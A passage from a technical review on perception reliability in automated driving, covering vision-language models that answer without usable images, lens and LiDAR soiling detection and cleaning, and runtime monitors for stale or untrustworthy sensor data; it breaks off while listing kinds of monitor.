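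At each step, the language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the image tokens V and the text tokens T:

p(next piece | V, T)

These probabilities always add up to 1, so the model always has something to write. If V comes from a black image, T still contains the question, and the reply follows whatever usually came after similar questions in training. Training may even encourage this, because it rewards a correct answer whether it came from the image or the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed how much a question can reveal by training a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

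### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, the main test of this problem in driving. It uses 200 moments from DriveLM, a collection of questions about nuScenes recordings, and adds 15 corrupted versions of each. Including the originals, the six cameras give 200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200 images. The 1,261 original questions cover perception (such as how an object is moving), prediction of what objects will do next, planning of safe actions, and the car's own behaviour. Versions for the corrupted images bring the total to 20,498 questions.

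The corruptions fall into five groups:

- **Weather and light:** brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain
- **Objects on the lens:** water splashes and obstructions
- **Sensor failures:** dead cameras, lost frames and distorted colour saturation
- **Motion:** motion blur and zoom blur
- **Data transmission:** bit errors, reduced colours and heavy video compression

Xie and colleagues tested 12 models: GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two built for driving, DriveLM and Dolphins. GPT-3.5 graded the replies from 0 to 100 using a rubric.

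People answered the multiple-choice questions for 15 of the 200 moments. Corruption reduced their average scores by about a fifth, from 47.7 to 38.3 on perception and from 69.5 to 54.1 on behaviour. GPT-4o's scores barely changed, from 35.4 to 35.3 on perception and from 45.4 to 44.3 on behaviour, and most other models were similarly stable. The human sample was small, and human and model scores are not directly comparable because the perception rubric reserved half its points for an explanation, which the participants did not give, but the difference in the size of the drop is still striking.

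A model's score might stay stable on bad images because it can extract more from them than people can, or because it made little use of the images in the first place. To find out which, Xie and colleagues replaced the images with completely black ones.

### Blind guesses and visual gain

The difference between a model's two scores is its visual gain:

visual gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

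The table gives results on DriveBench's three-option multiple-choice perception questions for the seven models that beat random guessing on clean images.

| Model | Clean images | Black images | Visual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | −2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% | 2.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 20.5 |
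| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% | 36.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 37.0 |

Four of the seven models gained almost nothing from the images. People scored 93.3% on clean images, so the images did contain the answers. LLaVA-1.5 would score 100% if measured by the share of clean accuracy it retained.

The two lowest scores on black images are below the 33% expected from random guessing. These models may often have declined to choose an option, which is the right response to a black image but is scored as an error. A large visual gain can therefore come from using the image well, refusing to answer without it, or both.

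A model can score well without images when one answer is correct much more often than the others. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about how a vehicle will move, and the correct answer is "going ahead" for 700, "turn left" for 200 and "turn right" for 100. A model that always answers "going ahead" scores 700/1,000 = 70% without any image. If a second model scores 74% with images, it beats the first by only 4 points. It could have reached 74% by getting every "going ahead" question right and only 40 of the 300 turns, or 13%. Averaging the accuracy for each of the three answers lowers the first model's score to (100% + 0% + 0%) / 3 = 33%.

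In DriveLM's questions about the car's own behaviour, roughly 78.6% of the correct answers were "going straight". Xie and colleagues balanced the answers more evenly for DriveBench, but LLaVA-1.5 still scored 50% on perception, apparently by answering "going ahead" every time. GPT-4o scored 59%, only 9 points higher.

The wording of DriveBench questions can also help a model guess, because they often identify an object by camera and pixel position, which is enough for a plausible guess about its direction. Grading the explanations did not reliably expose such guesses. In one example, Qwen2-VL (72B) correctly answered "going ahead" with both the clean and the black image. GPT-3.5 gave both replies 75 points, although the reply to the black image described movement that was not visible.

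Images also made little difference in *DriveAction* (2025), a test of driving decisions. GPT-4o scored 88.8% with all its inputs and 86.5% without images. Removing the images lowered the tested models' scores by 3.3% on average.

The result of a blind test depends on how researchers remove the image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the image was left out without comment. Telling a model that the image is missing can therefore make it look more dependent on images than it is. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) uses a wider set of controls, including a grey image, random noise, a frame from a different drive, and another frame from the same drive, which best imitates a frozen camera. It also submits the true frame twice to measure how much replies vary by chance.

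### Changing the weather and the question

A model can use an image without using the part that matters. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) looked for this problem in six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They ran four tests using 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights.

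The first compared answers with and without an image. With images, the models scored between 60.1% and 78.3% on bad-weather questions and between 63.7% and 80.2% on junction questions. Some of this accuracy came from favoring one answer. On the weather questions, Moondream was right 76.0% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" but only 46.5% when it was "no". SmolVLM had the opposite bias, scoring 43.8% when the answer was "yes" and 85.8% when it was "no". With a blank image, models often still gave confident driving advice and refused inconsistently.

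For the second test, Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes. The models changed their answers in 29.2% of cases on average, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. Some answers should stay the same, because fog affects whether a driver needs headlights but not whether the road has a junction. But Moondream's low figure fits its poor result on clear days, when it scored 36.6% and often recommended unnecessary bad-weather precautions.

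The third test changed the wording of the questions. On the weather questions, the models gave consistent answers to paraphrases 78.5% to 87.1% of the time. When the question contained a negation, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2%, about as well as guessing or worse. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73.4%. A model that gives the same answer to "should the driver stop?" and "should the driver not stop?" is wrong on one of them, regardless of image quality.

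The fourth test covered the positions and likely movements of road users at junctions. Overall accuracy ranged from 36.2% for Moondream to 78.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, but no model exceeded 62.3% on questions about what the car should do. These accuracies exclude replies that were not a clear yes or no, so they do not show whether a model declined to answer when it should have.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on four sets of questions, with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and partial blockage of the lens. On DrivingVQA, which comes from French driving theory tests, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. On NuScenes-QA-mini, where models count objects and describe where they are, glare reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and Gemma 4's from 38.0% to 29.8%.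 These losses are more evidence that models use their images. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving questions, scored slightly higher under all four corruptions than on clean images. How much a model relies on the image therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

Qwen3.5's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 49.5 points on clean images to 63.4 in glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 42 + 50 = 92% on clean images and 30 + 63 = 93% in glare. A car that slowed down only when this confidence dropped would not have slowed down in glare.

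### Visual Evidence Augmentation

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention, the weight that each layer of a model gives to each piece of its input. Early layers concentrated on the text. Deeper layers often gave most weight to the part of the image that contained the answer, even when the model answered wrongly.

Their method, Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), uses this attention to edit the image, without further training. About 100 images with marked answer regions are enough to identify the layers whose attention best matches those regions. For each new question, VEA averages the attention of these layers over small patches of the image, removes isolated peaks and smooths the result into a mask e between 0 and 1. It then darkens the rest of the image:

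new pixel = (α + (1 − α) · e) · old pixel

With α = 0.5, a pixel keeps its full brightness where e = 1 and loses half where e = 0. The model then answers from the edited image. On questions about text in documents and photographs, VEA raised the accuracy of eight models by 5.67 points on average. It also helped one model when Liu and colleagues added noise or hid parts of the image. However, VEA can only emphasise information that is still in the image, so a black pixel stays black whatever the mask.

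Mammen and colleagues got mixed results in driving. The table gives the lowest and highest changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across clean images and the four corruptions. The questions in STRIDE-QA are about distances and directions over several frames.

| Model | DrivingVQA | NuScenes-QA-mini | STRIDE-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | +0.7 to +5.0 | −0.3 to +5.4 | +5.5 to +8.6 |
| Gemma 4 | −0.6 to +3.0 | −0.8 to +0.1 | −2.4 to +1.6 |
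| LLaVA-OneVision | −0.4 to +1.4 | −4.0 to −1.2 | +1.1 to +3.3 |
| DriveFusionQA | −0.4 to +1.3 | −1.4 to +1.3 | −1.6 to +1.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +6.7 to +7.8 | +3.2 to +8.5 | −4.1 to −1.3 |

Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, gained most on two sets and lost accuracy on the third. Mammen and colleagues attribute the loss to VEA highlighting places in an image without adding information about motion. On the fourth set, which has only 50 questions, the changes ranged from −14 to +9 points and are too noisy to interpret. Alpamayo's confidence became less reliable on DrivingVQA even though its accuracy rose. VEA usually added less than a second per question but took up to about 3 seconds in one case, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres.

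### Prompting and training models to decline

Naming the corruption in the prompt can make models decline to answer more often. When Xie and colleagues did this, some models replied that they could not judge the object from such an image. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points, partly because such replies receive no credit. LLaVA-1.5 (13B) hardly changed its answers, although it correctly named the type of motion corruption about 80% of the time when asked directly. In a car, the prompt could name the corruption only if another component had already detected it.

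In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested how well a general instruction gets models to decline unanswerable questions. They altered science questions so that the supplied material was not enough to answer them. With a standard prompt, GPT-5 declined 4.9% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2%. A prompt that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer raised these rates to 37.2% and 41.7%, but GPT-5's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68.3% to 61.8%. Models declined more readily when evidence was absent than when it was degraded or contradictory, which is a concern for images degraded by fog or dirt. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that reliable refusal requires training.

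Training has worked much better on driving questions. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, paired each question with one set of images that contained the necessary evidence and another that did not. For example, a single frame may show a car clearly but not whether it is moving. Without special training, five open models answered anyway in 30% to 71% of the cases with insufficient evidence. After training on such pairs, Gemma 4's rate fell from 30.4% to 0.4% and Qwen3-VL's from 50.7% to 1.7%. Both also became more accurate when the evidence was sufficient, so they had not learned to refuse every question. However, the images themselves were undamaged, so a model trained to ask for missing frames may still answer when mud obscures the image.

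*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings from real fog, rain and snow, and some from normal weather. The models had to say whether a given sensor could observe an object fully, partly or not at all. GPT-5 was right 43.6% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.5% and Alpamayo 12.2%. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 41.3% to 66.3%.

The same models did far better when Yan and colleagues asked for a suitable fallback, such as a more cautious action. GPT-5 scored 92.2%, Gemini scored over 99%, and Alpamayo scored 99.6%, compared with 12.2% on the earlier questions. But if the cautious option is nearly always correct, a model can choose it without the image. The gap between Alpamayo's two scores makes this explanation plausible, and testing the fallback questions without images would settle it.

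### From open models to vehicles

Most of the detailed driving results come from small open models, partly because researchers can inspect and retrain them. Mammen and colleagues limited their study to models with up to 10 billion parameters because larger ones are slower and more expensive to run in a car. Closed models have the same basic problem. When Asadi and colleagues asked closed models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six general and medical benchmarks, four closed models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images.

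The exact rates are unlikely to apply to a vehicle on the road, because a carmaker can train a model on its own data, add LiDAR or radar, and use a separate monitor to reject black images before they reach the model. Of the models tested, Alpamayo is the closest to a production system, but Mammen and colleagues tested its answers to questions, not the paths it plans.

Path planning needs a separate test without usable images, because the text input can contain strong clues. A model that receives the car's speed and a command to continue straight could produce a reasonable path on most roads without any image. Engineers can check for this by replacing the camera images with grey or outdated ones while keeping the text unchanged, then measuring how much the planned path changes in scenes with an obstacle ahead.

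## Detecting and removing dirt on lenses and sensor covers

A car can wash mud off its own cameras, but it cannot clear fog. Possenti and colleagues list mud, dirt and insects on the protective window as a fault that can affect every type of sensor. In an automatic cleaning loop, a neural network marks the soiled parts of an image, and software computes how much of the view they cover and where. The car then sprays the surface, blows air on it or heats it, and runs the network again on new images to check that the view is clear.

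Much of the published research on detecting dirt comes from Valeo, a car-parts supplier that makes wide-angle fisheye cameras for parking. These cameras sit on the outside of the car, where the tyres throw up mud and water.

### SoilingNet and TiledSoilingNet

For *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) collected 76,448 images by keeping every tenth frame of short recordings. Annotators drew rough outlines around the soiling and marked it as opaque if it hid the scene completely, or transparent if it blurred the scene but let colours through. The soiling network shares its first layers with the car's object detector, so it adds little computation.

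In one test, SoilingNet labelled tiles of 64 by 64 pixels from four cameras. On each camera it found about 99% or more of the soiled tiles (recall), but only 59% to 71% of the tiles it flagged were soiled (precision). At the front camera's rates, for every 1,000 soiled tiles, it would find 992 and wrongly flag about 680 clean ones. Motion blur at high speed often looked like transparent soiling.

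Each false alarm wastes water from a tank that somebody has to refill. When SoilingNet classified whole images, its false-positive rate was 14%. At that rate, a car that checked one camera every second and sprayed at every alarm would wash a clean lens about 500 times an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would prevent some washes triggered by brief errors, such as those caused by motion blur, but not those triggered by errors that last for minutes.

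SoilingNet's successor changed what the network predicts. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, used 105,987 images and divided each into a grid of 4 by 4 tiles. They also added a "semi-transparent" class between transparent and opaque. Earlier networks gave each tile the label of its largest class, and the car washed the lens if most tiles were not clean. Suppose a tile is 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. Its label is "clean", although dirt covers 53% of it. TiledSoilingNet instead predicts the coverage of each class:

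coverage of class k = pixels of class k in the tile / all pixels in the tile

The four values add up to 1. The typical error (the root mean square error) was about 0.1 for each class, so the network might estimate this tile's opaque share at 25% or 45%. This is accurate enough to distinguish a splash from a speck. The part of the network that computes coverage also runs about ten times faster than one that labels every pixel.

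Das and colleagues also tested the older method of assigning one label to each tile, which classified 87.4% of tiles correctly. Two-thirds of the tiles were clean, so labelling every tile clean would have scored 67%. The network misclassified fewer than 1% of soiled tiles as clean, but it misclassified 9% of clean tiles as soiled. It correctly classified 89% of opaque tiles but only 58% of transparent ones, which even the annotators found hard to tell from semi-transparent ones. It often misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque dirt, and a bank of clouds can stay in view for a long time.

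### The same splash in the sky and on the road

The total area of dirt is a poor guide to its danger because its position also matters. For example, a forward camera might produce an image of 1,280 by 800 pixels, in which an object 1 metre wide and 50 metres away spans 20 pixels. A splash of mud 160 pixels wide and 200 high would cover 3.1% of that image. Over the sky, it would hide clouds and perhaps an overhead sign. At the height of the road ahead, it would hide a strip 160/20 = 8 metres wide at 50 metres, more than two traffic lanes. The mud moves with the camera, so it would keep blocking the same part of the view as the car drives on.

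Software can account for this by giving each tile a weight:

S = Σ w_i · c_i

Here c_i is the opaque coverage of tile i, and w_i is the tile's importance, with the weights adding up to 1. On a 4-by-4 grid, the splash covers half of one tile. S is 0.005 if that tile shows sky and has a weight of 0.01, and 0.15 if it shows the road ahead and has a weight of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.05, the car washes the lens only in the second case. The weights have to suit the task, since a program that reads traffic lights needs the upper tiles. Csikor and Hollósi found that simulated mud did the most harm near the centre of the image, which also supports weighting by position.

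If the car does not wash the lens, it can keep using the clean tiles of the image and give the soiled ones less weight. This is safest for older vision programs that process each part of an image separately. Uřičář and colleagues point out that neural networks combine information from the whole image, so mud covering the sky in an image could still affect a network's output for the road.

### DirtyGAN

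Real images from soiled lenses are slow to collect. Valeo's engineers put dirt on a lens, drove around, cleaned it and started again. To measure the harm that dirt does, they also needed to record exactly the same scene with a clean and a dirty lens, but they could not do this.

In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues created artificial dirt with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers started with CycleGAN, which trains one generator to turn clean images into soiled ones and another to reverse the change. Training penalises any difference between an original image and the version that has passed through both generators, so it does not need matching pairs of clean and dirty images.

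CycleGAN alters the whole image, however, including parts that should stay clean. In a first version of their method, Uřičář and colleagues used another network to find the dirt in the generated image I_s. This gave a soft-edged mask m (0 for clean areas, 1 for dirt). They then copied only the dirt onto the original image I:

Î = (1 − m) · I + m · I_s

The mask also serves as the label, so nobody has to outline the dirt by hand.

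The full method, DirtyGAN, also controls the shape of the dirt. It compresses the outlines of real dirt into short lists of numbers. Mixing two similar lists, z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂ with α between 0 and 1, produces a new outline between the two originals. CycleGAN then adds dirt only inside that outline.

The table shows how well a soiling detector did on 2,000 real images after training on different data.

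| Training images | Score on real images |
|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.4% |
| 8,000 real | 74.0% |
| 8,000 real, plus flipped and contrast-adjusted copies (16,000 in total) | 78.2% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.7% |

The generated images worked poorly in place of real ones but helped a lot when added to them. Uřičář and colleagues attribute the low score in the first row to a lack of variety.

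Matching clean and dirty images also made it possible to measure how much dirt harms other tasks. A network that labels each pixel as road, car and so on scored a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 56.6% on clean images and 34.8% on artificially soiled ones. mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Training on soiled images raised the score on soiled images to 48.2% but lowered the score on clean images to 52.1%. The soiled images came from the simpler first version, which suits opaque dirt but not water drops, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of rain on a lens.

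### Leakage and wrong labels in WoodScape

Valeo released 5,000 real soiled images in the WoodScape dataset, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber found in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) that this split leaks information, because the images come from sequences of consecutive frames from one camera, usually seven or eight long, and frames from the same sequence appear in both sets. If 20% of the images are picked at random for testing, a test frame from a sequence of seven has only a 0.2⁶ chance, or about 1 in 16,000, that none of the other six frames are in the training set. A network can therefore score well on the test set by memorising a particular splash in a particular street.

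In *Classification of LIDAR Sensor Contaminations with Deep Neural Networks*, James, Puhlfürst and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell a clean LiDAR sensor window from a dusty one. It was right 100% of the time when the test scans came from the same application of dust as the training scans. After they cleaned the window and applied the same kind of dust again, accuracy fell to 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

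Scores from WoodScape's original split are therefore probably too high, but the tests would have to be repeated to find out by how much. The same doubt applies to SoilingNet and TiledSoilingNet. Both used Valeo's larger collection and balanced the classes between training and test sets, but neither paper mentions keeping each recording within a single set. TiledSoilingNet's images were taken half a second apart, too short a time for dried mud to look different. Das and colleagues also found that flipping and recolouring the training images lowered their validation scores, and suspected that the network had done better without these changes because it was memorising.

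Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each sequence together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. They also inspected the labels and found that an annotation error had cut off part of the outline in 685 images. Labels were ambiguous in 519 images and inconsistent in about 1,375, with the same scene marked, for example, transparent in one frame and semi-transparent in the next. If these groups do not overlap, they make up about half the dataset.

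Removing the worst training labels hardly changed accuracy. The strictest selection lowered it for most networks, probably because few images remained. However, Beránek and colleagues left the test labels unchanged, so a network that had learned the correct classes would be scored as wrong wherever a test label was wrong. The experiment therefore cannot show the full benefit of better labels.

Beránek and colleagues then trained nine networks to label every pixel. The best, FPNet, labeled 94.0% of pixels correctly. They concluded that this approach is superior to TiledSoilingNet, which scored 87.4%, but the comparison does not support that conclusion because the two figures come from different images, and one is a share of pixels and the other a share of tiles. They also took the tiles to be 4 by 4 pixels, whereas Das and colleagues had divided the whole image into a 4 by 4 grid of tiles.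 A fair test would convert FPNet's output into coverage per tile and score both networks on the same images. Coverage may be all a car needs to decide when to wash a lens.

### Finding dirt on a LiDAR

Dirt on a LiDAR's window reflects some of the laser light straight back. To identify the dirt, James and colleagues used only echoes from very close to the sensor, within 1.6 metres in one of their two views, and kept that space clear of other objects. They sprayed the window with salt or one of two test dusts, or covered it with frost. On freshly applied dirt, their network distinguished between a clean window, salt, frost and one of the dusts with 99% accuracy. With both dusts included, accuracy fell to 78%.

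Mistaking one type of dust for another does little harm, because both need washing. Mistaking dust for frost or a scratch matters more, because frost needs heat, and neither washing nor heat will remove a scratch. The reported accuracies are optimistic, because James and colleagues always covered the whole window and used part of their test data to tune the network.

Other studies also vary in how realistic their dirt was:

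- Qu, Barton and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Aware LiDAR Sensors in Autonomous Systems using a Convolutional Neural Network*, stuck markers of two sizes on a LiDAR and graded its view as clear, lightly impaired or heavily impaired. Accuracy was about 80% during tuning, with the same five scenes in the training and test data.
- Wei, Quo and colleagues (2025), in *LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based on Optimized PointNet*, simulated mud and leaves on a LiDAR on city roads and told them from a clean window with over 99% accuracy.
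- Kim (2026), in *Development of technology to distinguish contaminants using LiDAR near-field point cloud*, used data from 22,000 kilometres of driving in the United States. The method computes twelve features from nearby echoes to separate eight contaminants, so that a car can choose how to clean the sensor.

### Why dirt, darkness and an empty road look alike

If a LiDAR receives few echoes from one direction, dirt may be blocking the laser, a dark car may be absorbing it, or the road may be empty. Echoes from very close to the sensor can help identify dirt, but a thin film of water or oil may not produce clear ones.

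*LIDAROC* (Jati, Molan and colleagues, 2024) recorded the effects of real dirt on a LiDAR's cover. The recordings include water, mud, dust, salt water, oil and foam in three amounts, with targets 5 metres away in a tunnel and 10 or 20 metres away in a car park. Object detectors missed objects, reported ones that were not there and made errors with high confidence. A follow-up, *ANZIL* (Jati, Molan and colleagues), used these recordings to train contamination detectors. A scan through a clean cover at 20 metres could resemble one through a wet cover at 5 metres, because distance and water both weaken the echoes.

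This similarity caused errors in simple methods. Jati and colleagues trained one classifier on 28 summary statistics, such as the average strength of the echoes. After training on the scans at 20 metres, it was right 89% of the time at 10 metres but only 17% in the tunnel. Their own network divides the space into half-metre cubes, links neighbouring occupied cubes and learns from the pattern of positions and echo strengths. After the same training, it was right 94% of the time in the tunnel. Across all six combinations of training and test sites, it detected an average of 96% of the contaminated scans. Most of the scans it missed had only light contamination.

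They also measured whether discarding suspect scans would make an object detector safer:

benefit = confident errors discarded / all confident errors

cost = confident correct results discarded / all confident correct results

PointRCNN, a detector trained on clean data, made errors with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 4,047 scans from the three sites. The contamination network caught 97% to 100% of these scans, depending on where it had been trained. It also discarded scans that PointRCNN had handled correctly despite the dirt, though it discarded fewer of them with a higher alarm threshold. A discarded scan becomes missing data, so the car still needs another source of information or a fallback.

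In a road test, the network trained in the tunnel flagged 95% of scans from a mud-covered LiDAR during light rain. This is good evidence that it can work outside the tunnel, although the test included only one kind of dirt.

At night, a dark street and a covered lens can both produce a dark image with little detail. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a program that distinguishes the two for fixed surveillance cameras by comparing the brightness and texture of each frame with an average of recent clean frames. In the main test, the program reported a covered lens if texture fell below 45% of the reference while average brightness changed by 20 to 45 levels (on a scale of 0 to 255) and stayed between 60 and 120.

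Suppose a program's reference brightness is 100. If texture drops to 30% of normal and brightness to 70, the program reports that the lens is covered. If someone switches off the lights and brightness drops to 20, the change is too large for this rule to apply. This rule would also miss a lens cap, so the program checks separately for large jumps in brightness. It never adds suspect frames to the reference, because the reference would then gradually shift to match a lens that stayed covered.

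The surveillance program raised no false alarms in about nine hours of ordinary video, but it is not designed to detect small patches of dirt. A camera on a moving car is also harder to monitor because the scene keeps changing, although the movement can help reveal mud, which stays at the same pixels while the street moves past. This clue is missing when a car starts in a dark garage after mud has dried on its lens overnight. As a precaution, the surveillance program treats a nearly black image at start-up as a covered lens, so it would raise a false alarm in that garage if the lens were clean.

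### Washing, blowing and heating

The cleaning system in *SoildNet* (2019), another network for detecting soiling, sprays warm water from its own tank when dirt affects a substantial part of the image. Valeo's system in SoilingNet also uses warm water, which can melt ice, and some versions add an air blower to remove the leftover drops. In cars that rely on a human driver, the soiling detector may only warn that the cameras are unreliable, which Tesla's visibility monitor is also meant to do.

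The check after cleaning is necessary because washing can soil the lens. Uřičář and colleagues include water and detergent foam among the common types of soiling. If the detected soiling covers the same area after a second wash, more water is unlikely to help. The cause may be a scratch, or the network may be mistaking a cloud for mud. The car should then stop spraying and treat the camera as degraded.

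Rain is hard to wash away because new drops keep arriving. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) blew air across a camera on a research car to keep drops off the lens. Their blower can blow air at up to 338 kilometres an hour, can supply several cameras through tubes, and costs less than 100 euros in total. They rejected water-repellent coatings because these are only partly effective, and sprays because they wear off. Ultrasonic cleaners, which shake drops off the lens, cost over 100 euros for each camera.

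A test of the blower used a small pedestrian detector, which found the pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather, 8.3% in rain without the blower and 41.6% in rain with it. The blower helped a great deal, but the detector still missed the pedestrian in most of the rain frames. The test recorded 100 seconds in each condition with one camera, so the percentages could easily differ in other rain or at driving speed.

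### A lens that blurs nearby dirt

Where cleaning is impractical, as on a small drone, a lens could make the dirt less visible. In *Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a metalens that does this. A metalens is a flat piece of glass covered with structures smaller than a wavelength of light, which focus the light. It is much thinner than the stack of curved lenses in an ordinary camera.

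A metalens focuses each colour differently. If it focuses distant objects at a wavelength λ_d, it focuses a slightly longer wavelength λ from objects at the distance

z = λ_d · f / (λ − λ_d)

where f is the focal length. With λ_d = 450 nanometres and f = 4 millimetres, light of 490 nanometres is in focus from 450 × 4 / 40 = 45 millimetres away. A speck of dirt on a window at that distance would therefore look sharp in a slightly different shade of blue.

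Yoon and colleagues used a filter that passes some bands within each of the red, green and blue parts of the spectrum and blocks the others. They then optimised the lens by computer so that distant scenes are sharp in the bands that pass, while light that would form a sharp image of nearby dirt falls mostly in the blocked bands. The remaining light from the dirt spreads into a faint blur, which a neural network reduces further.

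The table compares the lens with a conventional metalens and with one designed for a wide range of colours but without the split spectrum. Each was tested with something in front of it, and the results are on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Task and obstruction | Conventional metalens | Wide-colour metalens | Split-spectrum metalens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects from a drone, behind a fence (mAP) | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.170 |
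| Outlining growths in endoscope images, behind a drop of blood (IoU) | 0.347 | 0.595 | 0.832 |
| Labelling street scenes, behind dirt (mIoU) | 0.467 | 0.460 | 0.670 |

The new lens clearly outperforms the other two metalenses, but the table does not include an ordinary car camera. Yoon and colleagues photographed printed pictures rather than real streets. They placed the obstructions about 4.5 centimetres from the lens, while mud on the outer lens of a car camera is usually much closer. The filter also removes light that a camera needs at night. The neural network took 41 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card to process an image of only 512 by 512 pixels.

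The lens opening imposes a more basic limit. It is just 2.5 millimetres wide, so even a small lump of mud can block all the light reaching it from some directions, and the neural network can then only estimate what was there. A wider opening would let more light pass around the mud, but a lump that covered the whole opening would still have to be removed.

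## Runtime monitors that judge whether an input can be trusted

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether an input or output can be trusted, whatever has gone wrong, whereas a soiling detector looks for one known problem. Some monitors need only a counter and a clock, while others compare an image with the training data or examine the network's internal signals. Any monitor can fail to report degradation (a miss) or report a problem when there is none (a false alarm).

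### Health checks for missing and late data

The simplest check is a timeout. A camera running at ten frames a second should deliver an image every 0.1 seconds, so software can report a fault if nothing arrives for 0.3 seconds. A frame counter finds shorter gaps. If frame 1,045 follows frame 1,042, two frames are missing. The counter returns to zero after a restart, so new frames can look like old ones. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted survey robot, therefore adds a session identifier that changes at each restart. It also uses a monotonic clock, which never jumps backwards the way an ordinary computer clock can when software corrects it.

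A frozen camera can pass these checks if its software keeps sending the last picture under new numbers, but several exact matches in a row still give it away. Random pixel noise makes a working camera's images differ slightly even when the car is standing still. (Completely black or overexposed images can also match exactly.) The fault toolkit of Possenti and colleagues includes a harder case, which mixes the current frame with one from d frames earlier:

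Ĩ_t = (1 − α) · I_t + α · I_(t−d)

Here α is the old frame's share of the mixture. On a moving car, every mixture is a new image, so a test for exact matches would miss the fault.

Timestamps reveal old data only if they record when the sensor made its measurement. The cameras used for the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) had no internal clock. A signal triggered them every 0.1 seconds, and a computer stamped each image on arrival, rounding the time down to a tenth of a second. An image taken at 12.30 seconds that arrived at 12.34 was correctly stamped 12.3. If the computer had been busy and received it at 12.45, the stamp would have been 12.4, making the image seem 0.1 seconds newer than it was. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 2.8 metres in that time. *Zephyron* proposes measuring such delays by pointing the camera at a light that flashes at a known moment.

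The maximum acceptable age of an image depends on how quickly the vehicle can stop. A vehicle at speed v needs a clear distance of

d = v · (A + T) + v² / (2a) + m

where A is the age of the oldest image that the system accepts, T is the delay before the brakes act, a is the braking deceleration and m is a safety margin. At 10 metres a second, with A = 0.2 seconds, T = 0.1 seconds, a = 5 metres per second squared and m = 1 metre, the vehicle needs 3 + 10 + 1 = 14 metres. If it accepts images up to 0.7 seconds old, it needs 19 metres.

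Simple rules can also test an image's content. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) describes a program for farm robots that counted how many pixels had each brightness value. When something covered a lens, the counts left their normal range and the program stopped analysing the images. The researchers also put a white square with a black cross in the lower part of the camera's view and checked that its computed 3D position was correct. This tested the software as well as the camera, though only for one part of the view. Rules like these are easy to audit. The surveillance program of Ma and colleagues attaches diagnostic data to each alarm, so an engineer can see why the alarm occurred.

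### Three kinds of monitor

Current, complete data can still mislead a neural network. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors for learned components into three kinds:

- An **ODD monitor** checks whether the system is operating in the conditions for which its engineers designed it.
- An **OOD monitor** checks whether the input resembles the training data.
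- An **out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor** looks for signs that this particular model is making an error.

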